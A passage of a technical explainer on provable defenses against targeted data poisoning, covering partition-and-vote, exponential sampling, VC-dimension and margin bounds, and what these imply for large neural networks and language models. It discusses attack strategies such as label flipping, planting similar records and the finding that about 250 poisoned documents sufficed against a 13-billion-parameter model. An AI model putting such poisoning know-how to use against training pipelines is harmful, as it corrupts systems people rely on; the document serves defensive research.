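Training on a small random subset, which works well for a coin, is too fragile for other classes, because a single poisoned example in the subset may be enough to change the prediction. The best subset size gives an excess error of about 1.9(dη)^(1/3), or 20% in the running example. Chornomaz and colleagues use the subset only to shorten the list of candidate rules:

1. Split the sample in half and draw √(d/4η) examples at random from the first half. In the running example that is 165.
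2. For each way the class can label those inputs, keep one rule that produces that labelling.
3. Measure the error L of each of these rules on the second half, and pick one at random with probability proportional to e^(−tL).

The rules kept in step 2 form a cover, meaning that every rule in the class agrees with one of them on nearly all inputs. Building a cover takes far fewer examples than finding the best rule, because the examples only have to separate rules that differ noticeably. The chance that any of the 165 examples is poisoned is at most about 3%. This step doesn't use their labels, so an attacker who only flips labels can't affect the cover.

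Step 3 is exponential sampling. If the cover contains m rules, the proof sets t = √(log m/η), which is about 640 here. A rule whose error on the second half is one percentage point higher is then about 600 times less likely to be picked. Even if the attacker makes every change in the second half, no rule's measured error moves by more than 0.02 percentage points, and its weight changes by at most about 14%. A larger t would favour accurate rules more strongly but also give the attacker more influence. These two effects balance at an excess error of order √(η log m). Since log m is at most about d times a logarithm, this is √(dη) up to logarithmic factors.

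The result shows what is possible in principle but doesn't give a method anyone could run, since for d = 11 the cover may contain up to 5 × 10¹⁷ rules.

### The connection with differential privacy

Exponential sampling comes from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. This limits a poisoner too, because a group of ηn records has at most roughly ηn times the influence of one record. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) confirmed that differentially private learners resist an attacker who can alter only a few examples and become vulnerable as the number grows. In its experiments, these learners resisted poisoning better than the theory predicted.

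Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, had already built nearly the same learner from a random subset, a cover and exponential sampling. They wanted predictions whose probabilities change by at most γ when one example changes, and they noted that this gives some protection against targeted poisoning. Their theorem implies the square-root rate. An attacker who changes ηn examples can move a prediction's probability by at most γηn. Setting this equal to the excess error α in their sample-size bound gives α of order √(dη·log(1/α)), with a slightly smaller logarithmic factor.

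This kind of stability is more than a defender needs when a perfect rule exists. It protects every input on every possible sample, whereas partition and vote leaves a few inputs unprotected. Dagan and Feldman prove that this stability requires at least (d − 1)/(8γα) examples even in the realizable case. By the same substitution, α can't be below √((d − 1)η/8), so the method can't reach the dη rate of partition and vote.

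### How loose the constants are

For large enough samples, Chornomaz and colleagues prove an upper bound of 36√(ηd)·log(e/ηd) on the best achievable excess error and a lower bound of √(dη)/36. In the running example, these are 933% and 0.09%. The upper bound falls below 100% only when ηd is below about 4 in a million or, for d = 11, when the attacker controls fewer than one example in 2.6 million. Guessing by coin toss never has an excess error above 50%, and the upper bound falls below that only when the attacker controls fewer than one example in about 13 million.

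Most of the 933% is an artefact of the proof. About 380 percentage points come from a general-purpose estimate of how well the cover represents the class. Exponential sampling accounts for fewer than 50 points when the sample is large, and much of the remainder comes from rounding up to get a simple formula.

The lower bound is loose as well. Suppose the biases of the d coins follow a bell curve centred on 1/2 with a standard deviation of √(dη/2). If the attacker always shifts the target coin's tosses away from the true answer, every learner's excess error is about √(dη/π). In the running example this is 1.9%, twenty times the published figure. Better proofs could therefore greatly reduce the 933%, but no proof can guarantee an excess error below about 1.9% for all distributions. Better proofs also can't remove the square root, so halving the excess error requires cutting the attacker's share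 of the data to a quarter of its size.

### Letting the attacker see the random bits

Randomizing can work even when the attacker sees the random choices. Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any randomized learner into one that does equally well when those choices are visible. The new learner draws a single random number r between 0 and 1. It then computes the probability that the original learner would predict 1 for the input, and predicts 1 if that probability is at least r.

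Suppose the learner predicts 1 with probability 50% on the honest sample, and the attacker can move that probability anywhere between 47% and 53%. If the true label is 1, the best attack is to lower it to 47%, whatever r is. The learner is then wrong if r is above 0.47, which happens 53% of the time. An attacker who sees r knows whether the attack will succeed, but can't use r to find a better one.

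Once r is fixed, the learner is deterministic, so there is some coin on which it is wrong almost every time. The guarantee still holds because the attacker must choose the coin before the learner draws r, and for any given coin only a small share of the possible values of r are bad. A bank could therefore publish its random seed, as long as it draws the seed after the population of borrowers is settled.

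### More data does not remove the error

The hard distributions for honest data have to change with the sample size n, but the hard coins depend only on d and η. Chornomaz and colleagues use a finite set of distributions. At every large enough sample size, a learner has an excess error of at least √(dη)/36 on at least one of them. Because the set is finite, at least one distribution must be hard at infinitely many sample sizes. The learner's excess error on that distribution may fall below this level at other sample sizes, but it can't stay there.

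Many other distributions are much easier for the learner. If each of the 11 coins lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, an attacker who controls 0.01% of the data can shift the target coin's apparent bias by only about 0.1 percentage points. With enough data, predicting each coin's majority outcome then gives almost no excess error.

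## What do the bounds say about a network with billions of parameters?

The VC dimension d of a standard neural network is at least of the order of the number of weights, and it can be many times larger. A guarantee of order dη is then useless even when the poisoning budget η is very small, sometimes even when only one example is altered.

### The VC dimension of a neural network

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, give a short argument that a ReLU network can shatter about half as many inputs as it has weights. Take any N distinct inputs:

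1. Project the inputs onto a line, in a direction that keeps them all apart.
2. Place one ReLU just before each input on the line. It outputs zero for every input further left and a positive number for every other input.
3. Choose the output weights from left to right. Only the first ReLU is active at the first input, so its weight alone decides that input's label. The second ReLU then fixes the label of the second input without affecting the first, and so on.

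For N inputs with k coordinates each, this construction uses k weights for the direction, N for the positions of the ReLUs and N for the outputs. A network with W weights can therefore shatter any set of (W − k)/2 inputs.

Deeper networks can shatter more inputs than they have weights, because one weight can store many labels. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) constructs a network that uses its weights as a lookup table. Suppose a million of the weights are numbers with 20 binary digits each. Each input specifies one of these numbers and a digit position, and the network outputs the digit at that position. Since the digits can be anything, the network can produce every labelling of the 20 million possible inputs. By the paper's count, the whole network needs 23 layers and 1,002,178 weights, including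 the million in the table.

"Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks" proves that, for ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W, where c and C are constants. The upper bound comes from counting the ways a network can label a fixed set of m inputs. The weights determine which ReLUs are active on which inputs. While that pattern stays fixed, the outputs are polynomials in the weights, and a limited number of polynomials can produce only a limited number of sign patterns. The network can therefore produce at most (4eLm)^(WL) labellings. Shattering the inputs requires all 2^m labellings, and 2^m eventually exceeds that limit as m grows, so m can't be much larger than WL·log W.

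The lower bound applies to the best arrangement of W weights, so other arrangements may have a smaller d. The theory also allows weights of unlimited precision. With 16-bit weights, the network has at most 2^(16W) different settings, so d is at most 16W regardless of the number of layers.

Language models use transformers, which add attention, a mechanism that lets the network look up information elsewhere in its input. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) shows that attention changes the answer very little. For inputs of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the VC dimension is at most of order LW·log(TW), and some transformers reach order LW·log(TW/L). The bounds depend on T because a transformer can use its input as a lookup table. With about 4,000 positions, one lookup can select any combination of 12 labels.

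Their result is for "hard" attention, which uses only the best-matching positions. Real language models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight smoothly over all positions, and Yang and colleagues warn that this can make d much larger. Upper and lower bounds still don't match for networks with such smooth operations, according to *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026). But the lower bound of order LW·log(W/L) comes from the ReLU layers, so it still holds for a softmax transformer that can switch its attention off.

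### What one poisoned example does to the guarantee

If an attacker alters one example out of n, then η = 1/n and dη = d/n. When d is larger than n, dη is larger than 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Large language models train on more tokens than they have weights, so their bounds at first look better than this. The largest model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Suppose that d equals the parameter count and each token is one example. One poisoned token then gives dη = 0.05. Multiplying by the constant of 19.6 derived earlier for partition and vote gives a guaranteed error of at most 98%. The constant of 42 that Hanneke and colleagues published gives 210%.

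Counting the votes exactly gives a better bound in this special case. If we split the data into three blocks and train a model on each, the attacker controls one vote, so an attack can succeed only if at least one model trained on honest data is wrong. Each has an error of at most 15%, so this happens for at most 45% of test inputs, which is slightly better than a coin toss. With two poisoned tokens, the best choice is seven blocks, and the bound is 122%. The smallest attack that worked on this model used 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, for which dη is 21,000.

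The bounds don't improve with scale if the data grow in proportion to the model. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget efficiently. Under that rule, one poisoned token gives dη = 1/20 at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, even the three-block argument needs about 12 trillion tokens to guarantee an error below 1% against one poisoned token.

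This is only an illustration, because language modelling isn't binary classification. A model chooses among many thousands of possible next tokens, and the VC dimension covers only two labels, although there are generalizations to more. Most of the other simplifications make the guarantee look better than it is:

- The lookup-table construction with 13 billion weights has a VC dimension of about 260 billion, as many as there are tokens. With 16-bit weights d could still be up to 208 billion.
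- Tokens in the same document aren't independent draws. If documents average 1,000 tokens and each counts as one example, n falls to 260 million and d/n rises to 50.
- The text so far rarely determines the next token, so no rule is free of errors and the agnostic rate √(dη) applies. One poisoned token gives 22% before any constants, and the explicit bound of Chornomaz and colleagues gives more than 3,000%.

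### Why the clean bound fails too

The bounds can be uninformative even without an attacker. On honest data the realizable bound is d/n, which for the language model is 5% if d is the parameter count, 80% if d is 208 billion, and 100% if d is 260 billion. Image classifiers often have more weights than training images, so their bound exceeds 100% even if d is only the parameter count.

The class that matters might be much smaller if training never reaches most of the rules a network could compute. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2016 in a now widely cited experiment. They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained ordinary networks on this data without changing the training settings. The table shows their results with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off.

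| Network | Weights per training image | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 33 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet | 28 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 35 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 24 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than usual. They also memorized images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. It still fitted 91.2% with dropout and weight decay, two standard safeguards against memorization, although the small Alexnet failed to fit random labels under weight decay.

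This rules out any useful bound on the gap between training and test error that depends only on the class and the number of examples. With random labels, Inception makes no errors on the training images and is wrong on 90% of new ones, so a valid bound on the gap must be at least 90%. The same bound applies with true labels, because the class and the number of images are unchanged, but the real gap is then only 14%. A bound can be smaller for the true labels only if it depends on the labels.

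The experiment also suggests a lower bound on the VC dimension, d, of the rules that training can reach. Zhang and colleagues expect the same behaviour with only two categories. In that case, if training could fit only a tiny share of all possible labellings, it would almost certainly fail on one drawn at random. Suppose it can fit just 1% of them. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a counting result, the rules it can reach then shatter some set of more than 24,000 of the 50,000 images. So d/n is at least about 0.49, and the clean guarantee is barely better than a coin toss even for the reachable rules.

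Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the experiment doesn't contradict the theory, because the guarantee requires a small class and these classes aren't small. They also review double descent, a pattern that researchers reported and named in 2019. As a network grows, its test error can fall, rise until the network is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fall again. A bound that only gets worse as d grows can't explain the second fall.

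A popular explanation is that training tends to find a simple rule among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this simplicity is a property of an individual rule, while the classical theorems are about the size of a class of rules. They know of no theorem connecting this kind of simplicity to accuracy on new data. An example from Zhang and colleagues supports their caution. Simplicity is often measured by the norm, or overall size, of a rule's coefficients, with a smaller norm counting as simpler. For one method of recognizing handwritten digits, better preprocessing cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% while the norm rose from 220 to 390.

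Bounds based directly on the VC dimension are still not useful for large networks. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, compare families of bounds for deep networks and list the VC bound as neither computable nor informative. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, attribute the problem in language models largely to their huge number of parameters.

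### The same limit for altered test inputs

Some attackers alter the test input instead of the training data, for example by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that a learner can keep its error against such attacks to order d/n, plus a term for the confidence level, if some rule in the class withstands every allowed alteration. The number of examples needed therefore grows at most linearly with d, whereas the best earlier bound was exponential in d.

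The method again relies on voting. It draws many random subsamples of the training data and finds, for each one, a rule that is correct on the examples and all their allowed alterations. The majority vote of these rules can be robust even when a single rule isn't. Montasser cites earlier work showing that, for some classes with d = 1, no learner that outputs a rule from the class can succeed.

Because the new bound is linear in d, it is no more useful for large networks than the clean bound. For the small Inception network, d/n is 33 if d equals the number of weights. The number of votes must also grow with the dual VC dimension, which equals d for some common classes and is exponential in d for others. If the dual dimension equaled d for a network with 13 billion parameters, the method would have to train billions of models.

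### Three meanings of "pessimistic"

Someone who calls the dη bound pessimistic may be making any of three claims:

- The guarantee is empty, so it doesn't rule out any amount of error.
- There is a data distribution on which an attacker really can force that much error.
- This particular network, trained on its actual data, is that vulnerable.

The guarantee is empty, as the arithmetic above shows. The lower bounds show that bad distributions exist, but the largest error that the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues proves for them is 1%, even when dη is 21,000.

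The sharper version of their argument comes close to 50%. Suppose a class shatters 13 billion inputs, all equally likely and with unrelated labels. In a sample of 260 billion examples, each input appears about 20 times. If an attacker relabels about ten of the target's copies, the learner can do no better than guess its label. This works for almost any target, so about half of all predictions are open to attack by someone who controls roughly one example in 26 billion.

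The lower bound shows that every learner does badly on some distribution, but a particular network could still do well on photographs or English text. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about clean data, where a very flexible class may work well on the distributions that suit it.

A small dη wouldn't prove that a single network trained on all the data is safe either, because the upper bound covers only partition and vote.

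### Why natural data differ from the hard distribution

The labels in the hard distribution are unrelated to one another, so once the attacker has corrupted the copies of the target, the rest of the data doesn't help the learner predict its label. In natural data, the labels of similar inputs carry information about one another. If a training set contains thousands of photographs of cats, an attacker can delete every copy of one photograph and a network will probably still recognize the cat in it.

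In the random-label experiment, the CIFAR10 images have the main feature of the hard distribution, because the label of one image gives no information about the label of another. Inception then gets about 10% of new images right, which is chance. With true labels it gets 86% right, and the extra 76 percentage points come entirely from the information that the training labels give about new images.

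Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 training images resemble the target, and a learner predicts by majority vote among them. To change the prediction, an attacker must relabel about 500 images, or 1% of the dataset. In the hard distribution, those 1,000 images would be irrelevant, and the attacker would only have to relabel exact copies of the target.

Unlabelled images also contain structure that an attacker who only flips labels can't remove. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on randomly labelled CIFAR10 images and then on new images. In some settings the first stage helped with the real labels, because the networks had learned something about the images themselves, but in others it hurt.

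Similarity can also help the attacker. A network that generalizes from honest examples also generalizes from fake ones, so the loan applicant in the first section plants records of people like himself instead of copies of his own application. The number of fakes he needs depends on how many honest records resemble his and how much weight the network gives them, and the VC dimension measures neither.

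Some natural inputs also have very few relevant training examples. If an obscure person's date of birth appears in only three documents, an attacker who can alter those three controls nearly all the evidence about it, as in the hard distribution, and adding billions of unrelated documents doesn't change that.

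## How can a margin take the place of the VC dimension?

The partition-and-vote proof uses the VC dimension only to bound the error of a model trained on one unpoisoned block. Any other bound on that error works just as well. If a wide enough margin separates the two classes, the error has a bound that depends on the width of the margin rather than the number of dimensions, and so does the resulting poisoning bound.

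### The bound in terms of the learning curve

With blocks of 1/(7η) examples, an attack on a test input can succeed only if at least 5/14 of the models would mislabel it after training on honest data. Let ε(m) be the base learner's expected error after training on m honest examples from the actual distribution, which is its learning curve. Markov's inequality then gives

adversarial risk ≤ 2.8 × ε(1/(7η)).

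Hanneke and colleagues prove this as a lemma, with a factor of 6 instead of 2.8. The lemma holds for any base learner and any distribution, and its statement involves no hypothesis class. They get the dη bound by substituting the worst-case learning curve, d/(m+1), into the lemma. Anyone who knows a better curve for their data can use that instead.

The difference can be very large. Suppose the data contain one common input and 500 rare inputs with unrelated labels, each rare input having a probability of 0.1%. If every labelling is possible, the VC dimension is 501, and the distribution-free bound is 9.8% for an attacker who controls 0.001% of the data. But a block of 14,286 examples contains about 14 copies of each rare input, and the probability that it misses a given one is less than one in a million. A base learner that memorizes labels has an adversarial risk below one in two million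 after voting.

Experiments can also supply the learning curve. The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues was wrong on about 14% of test images after training on 50,000 images. Someone with 350,000 such images could train seven of these networks on separate blocks and have them vote. One poisoned image could then force an error on at most about 40% of test images. The proof also works with ten categories, because a label with more than half the votes always wins. This guarantee is weak, but the VC bound for this network doesn't rule out any error rate, even without an attack.

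However, somebody has to know the clean learning curve. Measuring it requires examples that the attacker hasn't touched, which a defender may not have. The alternative is to derive the curve from an assumption about the data.

### Margins and clean error

The two labels are +1 and −1, and we assume that every input lies within a distance R of the origin. A distribution has margin γ if some half-space labels every example correctly and every input is at least γ away from its boundary. In symbols, there is a unit vector w and an offset b such that y(w·x + b) ≥ γ for every example (x, y). An empty strip of width 2γ then separates the classes. Only the ratio R/γ matters, because changing the units changes R and γ by the same factor. Some papers use "margin" for the full width of the strip, and the figures below are converted to the distance γ.

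Many half-spaces may fit a given sample. The maximum-margin separator is the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example, and it is also known as a hard-margin support vector machine, or SVM. Its expected error after training on n honest examples is at most

(R/γ)²/(n + 1).

This is the d/(n+1) bound with (R/γ)² in place of d. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published it in 1974. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, give a short proof for boundaries through the origin. It counts how many examples the separator would get wrong if each were left out of training in turn:

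1. The maximum-margin separator corresponds to the shortest vector f for which y(f·x) ≥ 1 on every example. Its length is 1/γ, where γ is the margin of the sample.
2. This vector is a weighted sum of the examples. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1/γ².
3. Suppose that a separator trained without a certain example gets that example wrong. Putting the example back then increases the squared length of f by at least 1/R². But an example with weight β can't increase it by more than β²R², so β must be at least 1/R².
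4. The weights add up to 1/γ², so at most (R/γ)² examples can have a weight that large.

So far the argument involves no probability and holds for any separable dataset. To get the expected error, we can draw n + 1 independent examples and leave one out as the test example. Each is equally likely to be left out, and at most (R/γ)² of them lead to a mistake when left out.

*Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) states the same bound for boundaries that need not pass through the origin. It also shows that the perceptron, a simple algorithm from 1958 that adjusts its boundary after each mistake, achieves the same rate up to a constant if it cycles through the data until it stops making mistakes. Training a model on each block therefore takes little compute.

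### A poisoning bound without the dimension

Inserting this learning curve into the lemma gives

adversarial risk ≤ 2.8 × 7η × (R/γ)² = 19.6 η(R/γ)².

With 4ηn blocks instead of 7ηn, the constant falls to 16, as it did for the VC dimension. The only new requirement is that the honest data have margin γ. The proof already treats every poisoned block as lost, so it still holds if such a block has a tiny margin or none, or if the attacker plants inputs far outside the ball of radius R.

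Suppose R = 1, γ = 0.1 and the inputs have a million dimensions. The attacker controls 0.001% of the data, or 100 examples out of ten million. The VC dimension of half-spaces is 1,000,001, so dη is about 10 and the distribution-free bound is vacuous. The margin lets us replace the VC dimension with (R/γ)², which is 100. The learner trains 700 separators on 14,286 examples each. A separator trained only on unpoisoned examples has an expected error of at most 0.7%, and the vote of all 700 has an adversarial risk of at most 2%. With the constant that Hanneke and colleagues use, the bound on the vote's risk would be about 4%.

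The bound is quite sensitive to the margin, because γ is squared. The table keeps R at 1.

| Margin γ | (R/γ)² | Bound on adversarial risk at η = 0.001% | Poisoned share at which the bound reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 0.2% | 1 in 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.0% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.03 | 1,111 | 22% | 1 in 220,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | none | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | none | 1 in 200 million |

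A margin helps only if γ is larger than about R/√k, where k is the number of dimensions. For example, in a million dimensions with R = 1, a margin of 0.001 gives (R/γ)² = 1,000,000, which is no better than the VC dimension.

### Why the rate cannot be improved in general

Requiring a margin limits how many unrelated inputs can appear in the kind of distribution that makes targeted poisoning so effective, but it doesn't rule out such distributions. If N points lie at distance R from the origin, each on its own axis, then for any labels a half-space can put every point on the correct side at distance R/√N from the boundary. Its normal vector gives every axis the same weight, with a plus or minus sign to match the label of the point on that axis. The distance is at least γ when N is at most (R/γ)², so with enough dimensions, half-spaces can still shatter about (R/γ)² points with margin γ, or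 100 points in the example above.

The lower bound of Hanneke and colleagues requires only a shattered set, so it applies here. Every distribution in their construction then has margin γ. So for any learner, the adversarial risk is at least η(R/γ)²/32 for some distribution with this margin, as long as that bound is below 1%. The sharper version of the argument given earlier raises the bound to nearly η(R/γ)². The best possible guarantee in the example is therefore between about 0.1% and 1.6%.

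Boundaries through the origin can shatter at most (R/γ)² points with margin γ if the points lie within distance R of the origin. To see why, suppose N such points x are shattered, and choose each label y, +1 or −1, by a coin toss. The sum of the vectors yx has a squared length of at most NR² on average, so for some labelling its length is at most R√N. But some half-space gives every point a margin of γ under that labelling, so the sum must also have a length of at least Nγ. Therefore Nγ is at most R√N, which means N is at most (R/γ)². *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (2026) states this limit as a VC dimension of at most 1/γ² for inputs of length 1. *The VC dimension of partial concept classes via Radon's theorem* (Ivanov, Jung and Naszódi, 2026) gives a similar proof that the VC dimension is at most 2/γ² + 2 in the unit ball if the boundary may lie anywhere.

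Strictly speaking, these are VC dimensions of a partial concept class, whose rules label some inputs 0 or 1 and leave the rest undefined. Here each half-space leaves the strip around its boundary undefined. A set of points is shattered only if the class can produce every labelling of it with no point left undefined. Noga Alon, Hanneke and two colleagues developed this framework in 2021. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) uses half-spaces with a margin to illustrate why it is needed, since standard PAC learning cannot express an assumption about the data. For some partial classes that are easy to learn, every way of filling in the undefined labels gives an ordinary class with unbounded VC dimension.

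Partition and vote extends to partial classes with little change. The one-inclusion graph algorithm can ignore rules that leave any of its inputs undefined, and its error is then at most d/(m+1), where d is the VC dimension of the partial class. The same argument as before then gives the poisoning bound of 19.6ηd.

This allows other kinds of gap. For example, a rule might label an input 1 if it is within a distance of 1 from some centre and 0 if it is more than 1 + δ away. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of such rules doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. For Euclidean distance, with inputs and centres in the unit ball, the VC dimension is at most 400/δ² + 2. When δ = 0.1, this limit is about 40,000, so the poisoning bound is below 10% only if the attacker controls fewer than one example in 7.8 million.

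The coin-toss calculation also shows why we can use margins to distinguish real labels from random ones, which we can't do with a bound based only on the class. If the labels of n inputs are random, the chance that any half-space through the origin separates them with margin γ is at most (R/γ)²/n. For 50,000 examples, R = 1 and γ = 0.1, this bound is 0.2%. A perfect fit with a wide margin is therefore strong evidence that the labels are related to the inputs. Without the margin, a perfect fit is no evidence of this when there are more dimensions than examples, because half-spaces can then usually fit any labels.

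### Whose margin counts

The γ in the poisoning bound is the margin of the clean distribution, which the defender doesn't see. On honest data this wouldn't be a problem. Hanneke and Kontorovich prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-margin separator has an error of at most

(4/n) × (6(r/γ)² + ln(e/δ)),

where r and γ are the radius and margin of the training sample itself. With a million honest examples, r = 1, γ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, this is 0.24%. The learner can compute it without knowing anything about the distribution except that the examples are independent draws.

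An attacker can make the sample's margin meaningless by replacing one example with a mislabeled copy of another honest example, because no half-space then fits the sample. The attacker can also make the margin look wider than it is by removing the few honest examples close to the boundary.

Suppose the defender finds a half-space that separates all but ηn of the examples in the poisoned sample with margin γ. Undoing the attacker's replacements can add at most another ηn exceptions, so the half-space separates all but 2ηn of the honest examples with that margin. With enough data, at most slightly more than a fraction 2η of the clean distribution then lies inside the strip or on the wrong side. However, finding the half-space with the fewest exceptions may take far too long, and the derivation above allows no exceptions.

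The learner can at least run partition and vote without knowing the margin γ, because the maximum-margin separator doesn't take γ as an input. The learner only needs η to choose the block size. If the true margin is 0.1, the 2% guarantee holds even if no one knows the margin.

Real datasets rarely have a completely empty strip, and even a few exceptions make the bound much weaker. If most but not all examples have margin γ, the best achievable excess error on clean data is of the order of √((R/γ)²/n), according to Hanneke and Kontorovich. For a block of 14,286 examples and γ = 0.1, that is about 8%, ignoring constants. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a bound on adversarial risk of 23% plus 2.8 times the share of exceptions, compared with 2% for an empty strip.

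### Attackers who add unlimited correct examples

The margin bound also assumes that the attacker's budget is limited. Blum and colleagues studied an attacker who knows the test input and can add any number of correctly labelled examples. Against this attacker, the number of dimensions matters again, even with a wide margin.

With no margin, half-spaces in two or more dimensions can't be learned at all under this attack. In the three-dimensional case of the proof, the honest inputs all have label 1 and lie on the circle where the true boundary cuts the surface of a ball. Given a test input x on this circle, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size on the ball that touches the first only at x. Every other point on the second circle is on the far side of the true boundary, so its correct label is 0. The attacker adds as many examples from the second circle as there are honest ones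 from the first. The learner sees two equal circles with opposite labels and can't tell which is honest. The label of x depends on which circle is honest, so the learner can do no better than guess.

This attack fails when there is a margin, because the honest inputs stay away from the boundary. Blum and colleagues give a learner that divides the ball into cells so small that none contains honest inputs of both classes. It labels a test input by looking up an example in the same cell. (The cells need to be about half as wide if the attacker may place points inside the margin, since a planted point could otherwise share a cell with honest points of the other class.) But the number of cells is of the order of (1/γ)^k in k dimensions, which is ten billion for γ = 0.1 and ten dimensions, and the learner needs examples in nearly every cell where inputs are likely to fall. In two dimensions, they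 instead use a binary search for the direction of the boundary, and the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than log(1/γ).

In the worst case, the number of training examples that any learner needs grows exponentially with the dimension, even with a margin. Blum and colleagues construct distributions in which every input is at least 1/16 from the boundary. The attacker adds a mirror image of every training example, arranged so that both labels are equally plausible for the test input. To keep the share of vulnerable inputs below ε in k dimensions, a learner needs more than e^((k−1)/128)/(192ε) examples. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR10 image, and ε = 1%, that is more than 13 billion.

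This is consistent with the margin bound, because the attacker here adds as many examples as the honest sample contains. Blum and colleagues show that if the attacker can add only t examples, a vote over 10t + 1 blocks needs on the order of dt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors.

Their results also show that without the vote, a single maximum-margin separator trained on all the data can be fragile even when the attacker adds just one correctly labelled example. In their construction, honest inputs with label 1 are spread over half the surface of a ball, and all those with label 0 are at the opposite pole. In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so a test input with label 1 is far from all the training examples. The attacker adds one example with label 0 just across the true boundary, closer to the test input than any honest example with label 1, and the separator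 gets the test input wrong.

With 10,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, this attack works on more than 6% of test inputs for a suitable choice of probabilities. Without an attack, the separator's error would be at most 0.04%, because the honest data have a margin of 1/2 and so (R/γ)² is 4. If the learner instead trains five separators on 2,000 examples each and takes a majority vote, the attacker controls one vote and needs two honest separators to be wrong as well. Each honest separator has an error of at most 0.2%, so by Markov's inequality the attack works on at most 0.5% of test inputs.

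### Efficient algorithms that output one half-space

A vote of separators is quick to train but isn't itself a half-space. Finding a single half-space that resists poisoning is harder computationally, and most of the work on it concerns malicious noise, where the attacker doesn't know the test input. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, compares the noise rates at which efficient algorithms can still reach an error of ε:

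- With a margin and no other assumption, the best rate is of the order of εγ√log(1/γ). Algorithms that minimize a convex loss, as most practical ones do, can't do better than order εγ. For ε = 1% and γ = 0.1, that is about 0.1%, ignoring constants.
- With no margin, but inputs from a bell-shaped or similarly well-behaved distribution, the rate is of order ε. This is the best order possible when nothing is known about the data.
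- With both a margin and a mixture of well-behaved distributions, Shen's algorithm tolerates a fixed noise rate, however small ε is.

The last result doesn't contradict Kearns and Li's limit of η/(1−η), because Shen's assumptions exclude the rare inputs that their proof relies on. For nearly every test input, a thin slab parallel to the boundary contains the input and enough honest examples with the same label to outweigh the bad ones.

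Shen's algorithm first solves a linear program to weight the training examples so that no small group of them can dominate in any direction. It then uses these weights to minimize the hinge loss, the standard loss for SVMs. The theorem assumes a margin only for the honest examples, and the learner doesn't need to know which ones they are.

The constants are far from practical. The tolerated noise rate is 2⁻³², or about one example in four billion. In a million dimensions, an error of 1% with 99% confidence requires a margin of about 0.085 and about 5 × 10¹⁶ examples. Shen notes that projecting the data onto fewer dimensions would reduce this number. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends the approach to half-spaces that use only a few of the input's coordinates.

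Shen's theorem concerns overall error, so it doesn't directly cover an attacker who designs the poison around one test input. The proof may extend to such attackers, because it shows that the algorithm labels an input correctly whenever the honest examples in that input's slab carry enough weight, and this condition doesn't depend on whether the attacker targeted the input.

### Two-layer networks

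Classes may have no gap between them in the original inputs but a clear gap in another representation. In *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021) use a representation from the network itself before training. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer of width h, and train only the weights going into that layer.

Each feature of an input x is the amount the untrained network's output would change in response to a small change in one of these weights. For each ReLU, the features are a scaled copy of x if the ReLU is active on x, and zeros otherwise. In a very wide network, training barely moves any single weight, so the output remains almost linear in these features. The trained network then behaves much like a half-space in hk dimensions, where k is the number of values in the input. Wang and colleagues scale every input to length 1 and assume that the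 classes have margin γ in the limit of infinite width.

This is enough for a bound on targeted poisoning. In the infinite-width limit, every feature vector has a squared length of 1/2, so (R/γ)² is 1/(2γ²). The adversarial risk of partition and vote with maximum-margin separators in this space is therefore at most 9.8η/γ². With γ = 0.1 and η = 0.001%, the bound is about 1%, even though the space has infinitely many dimensions.

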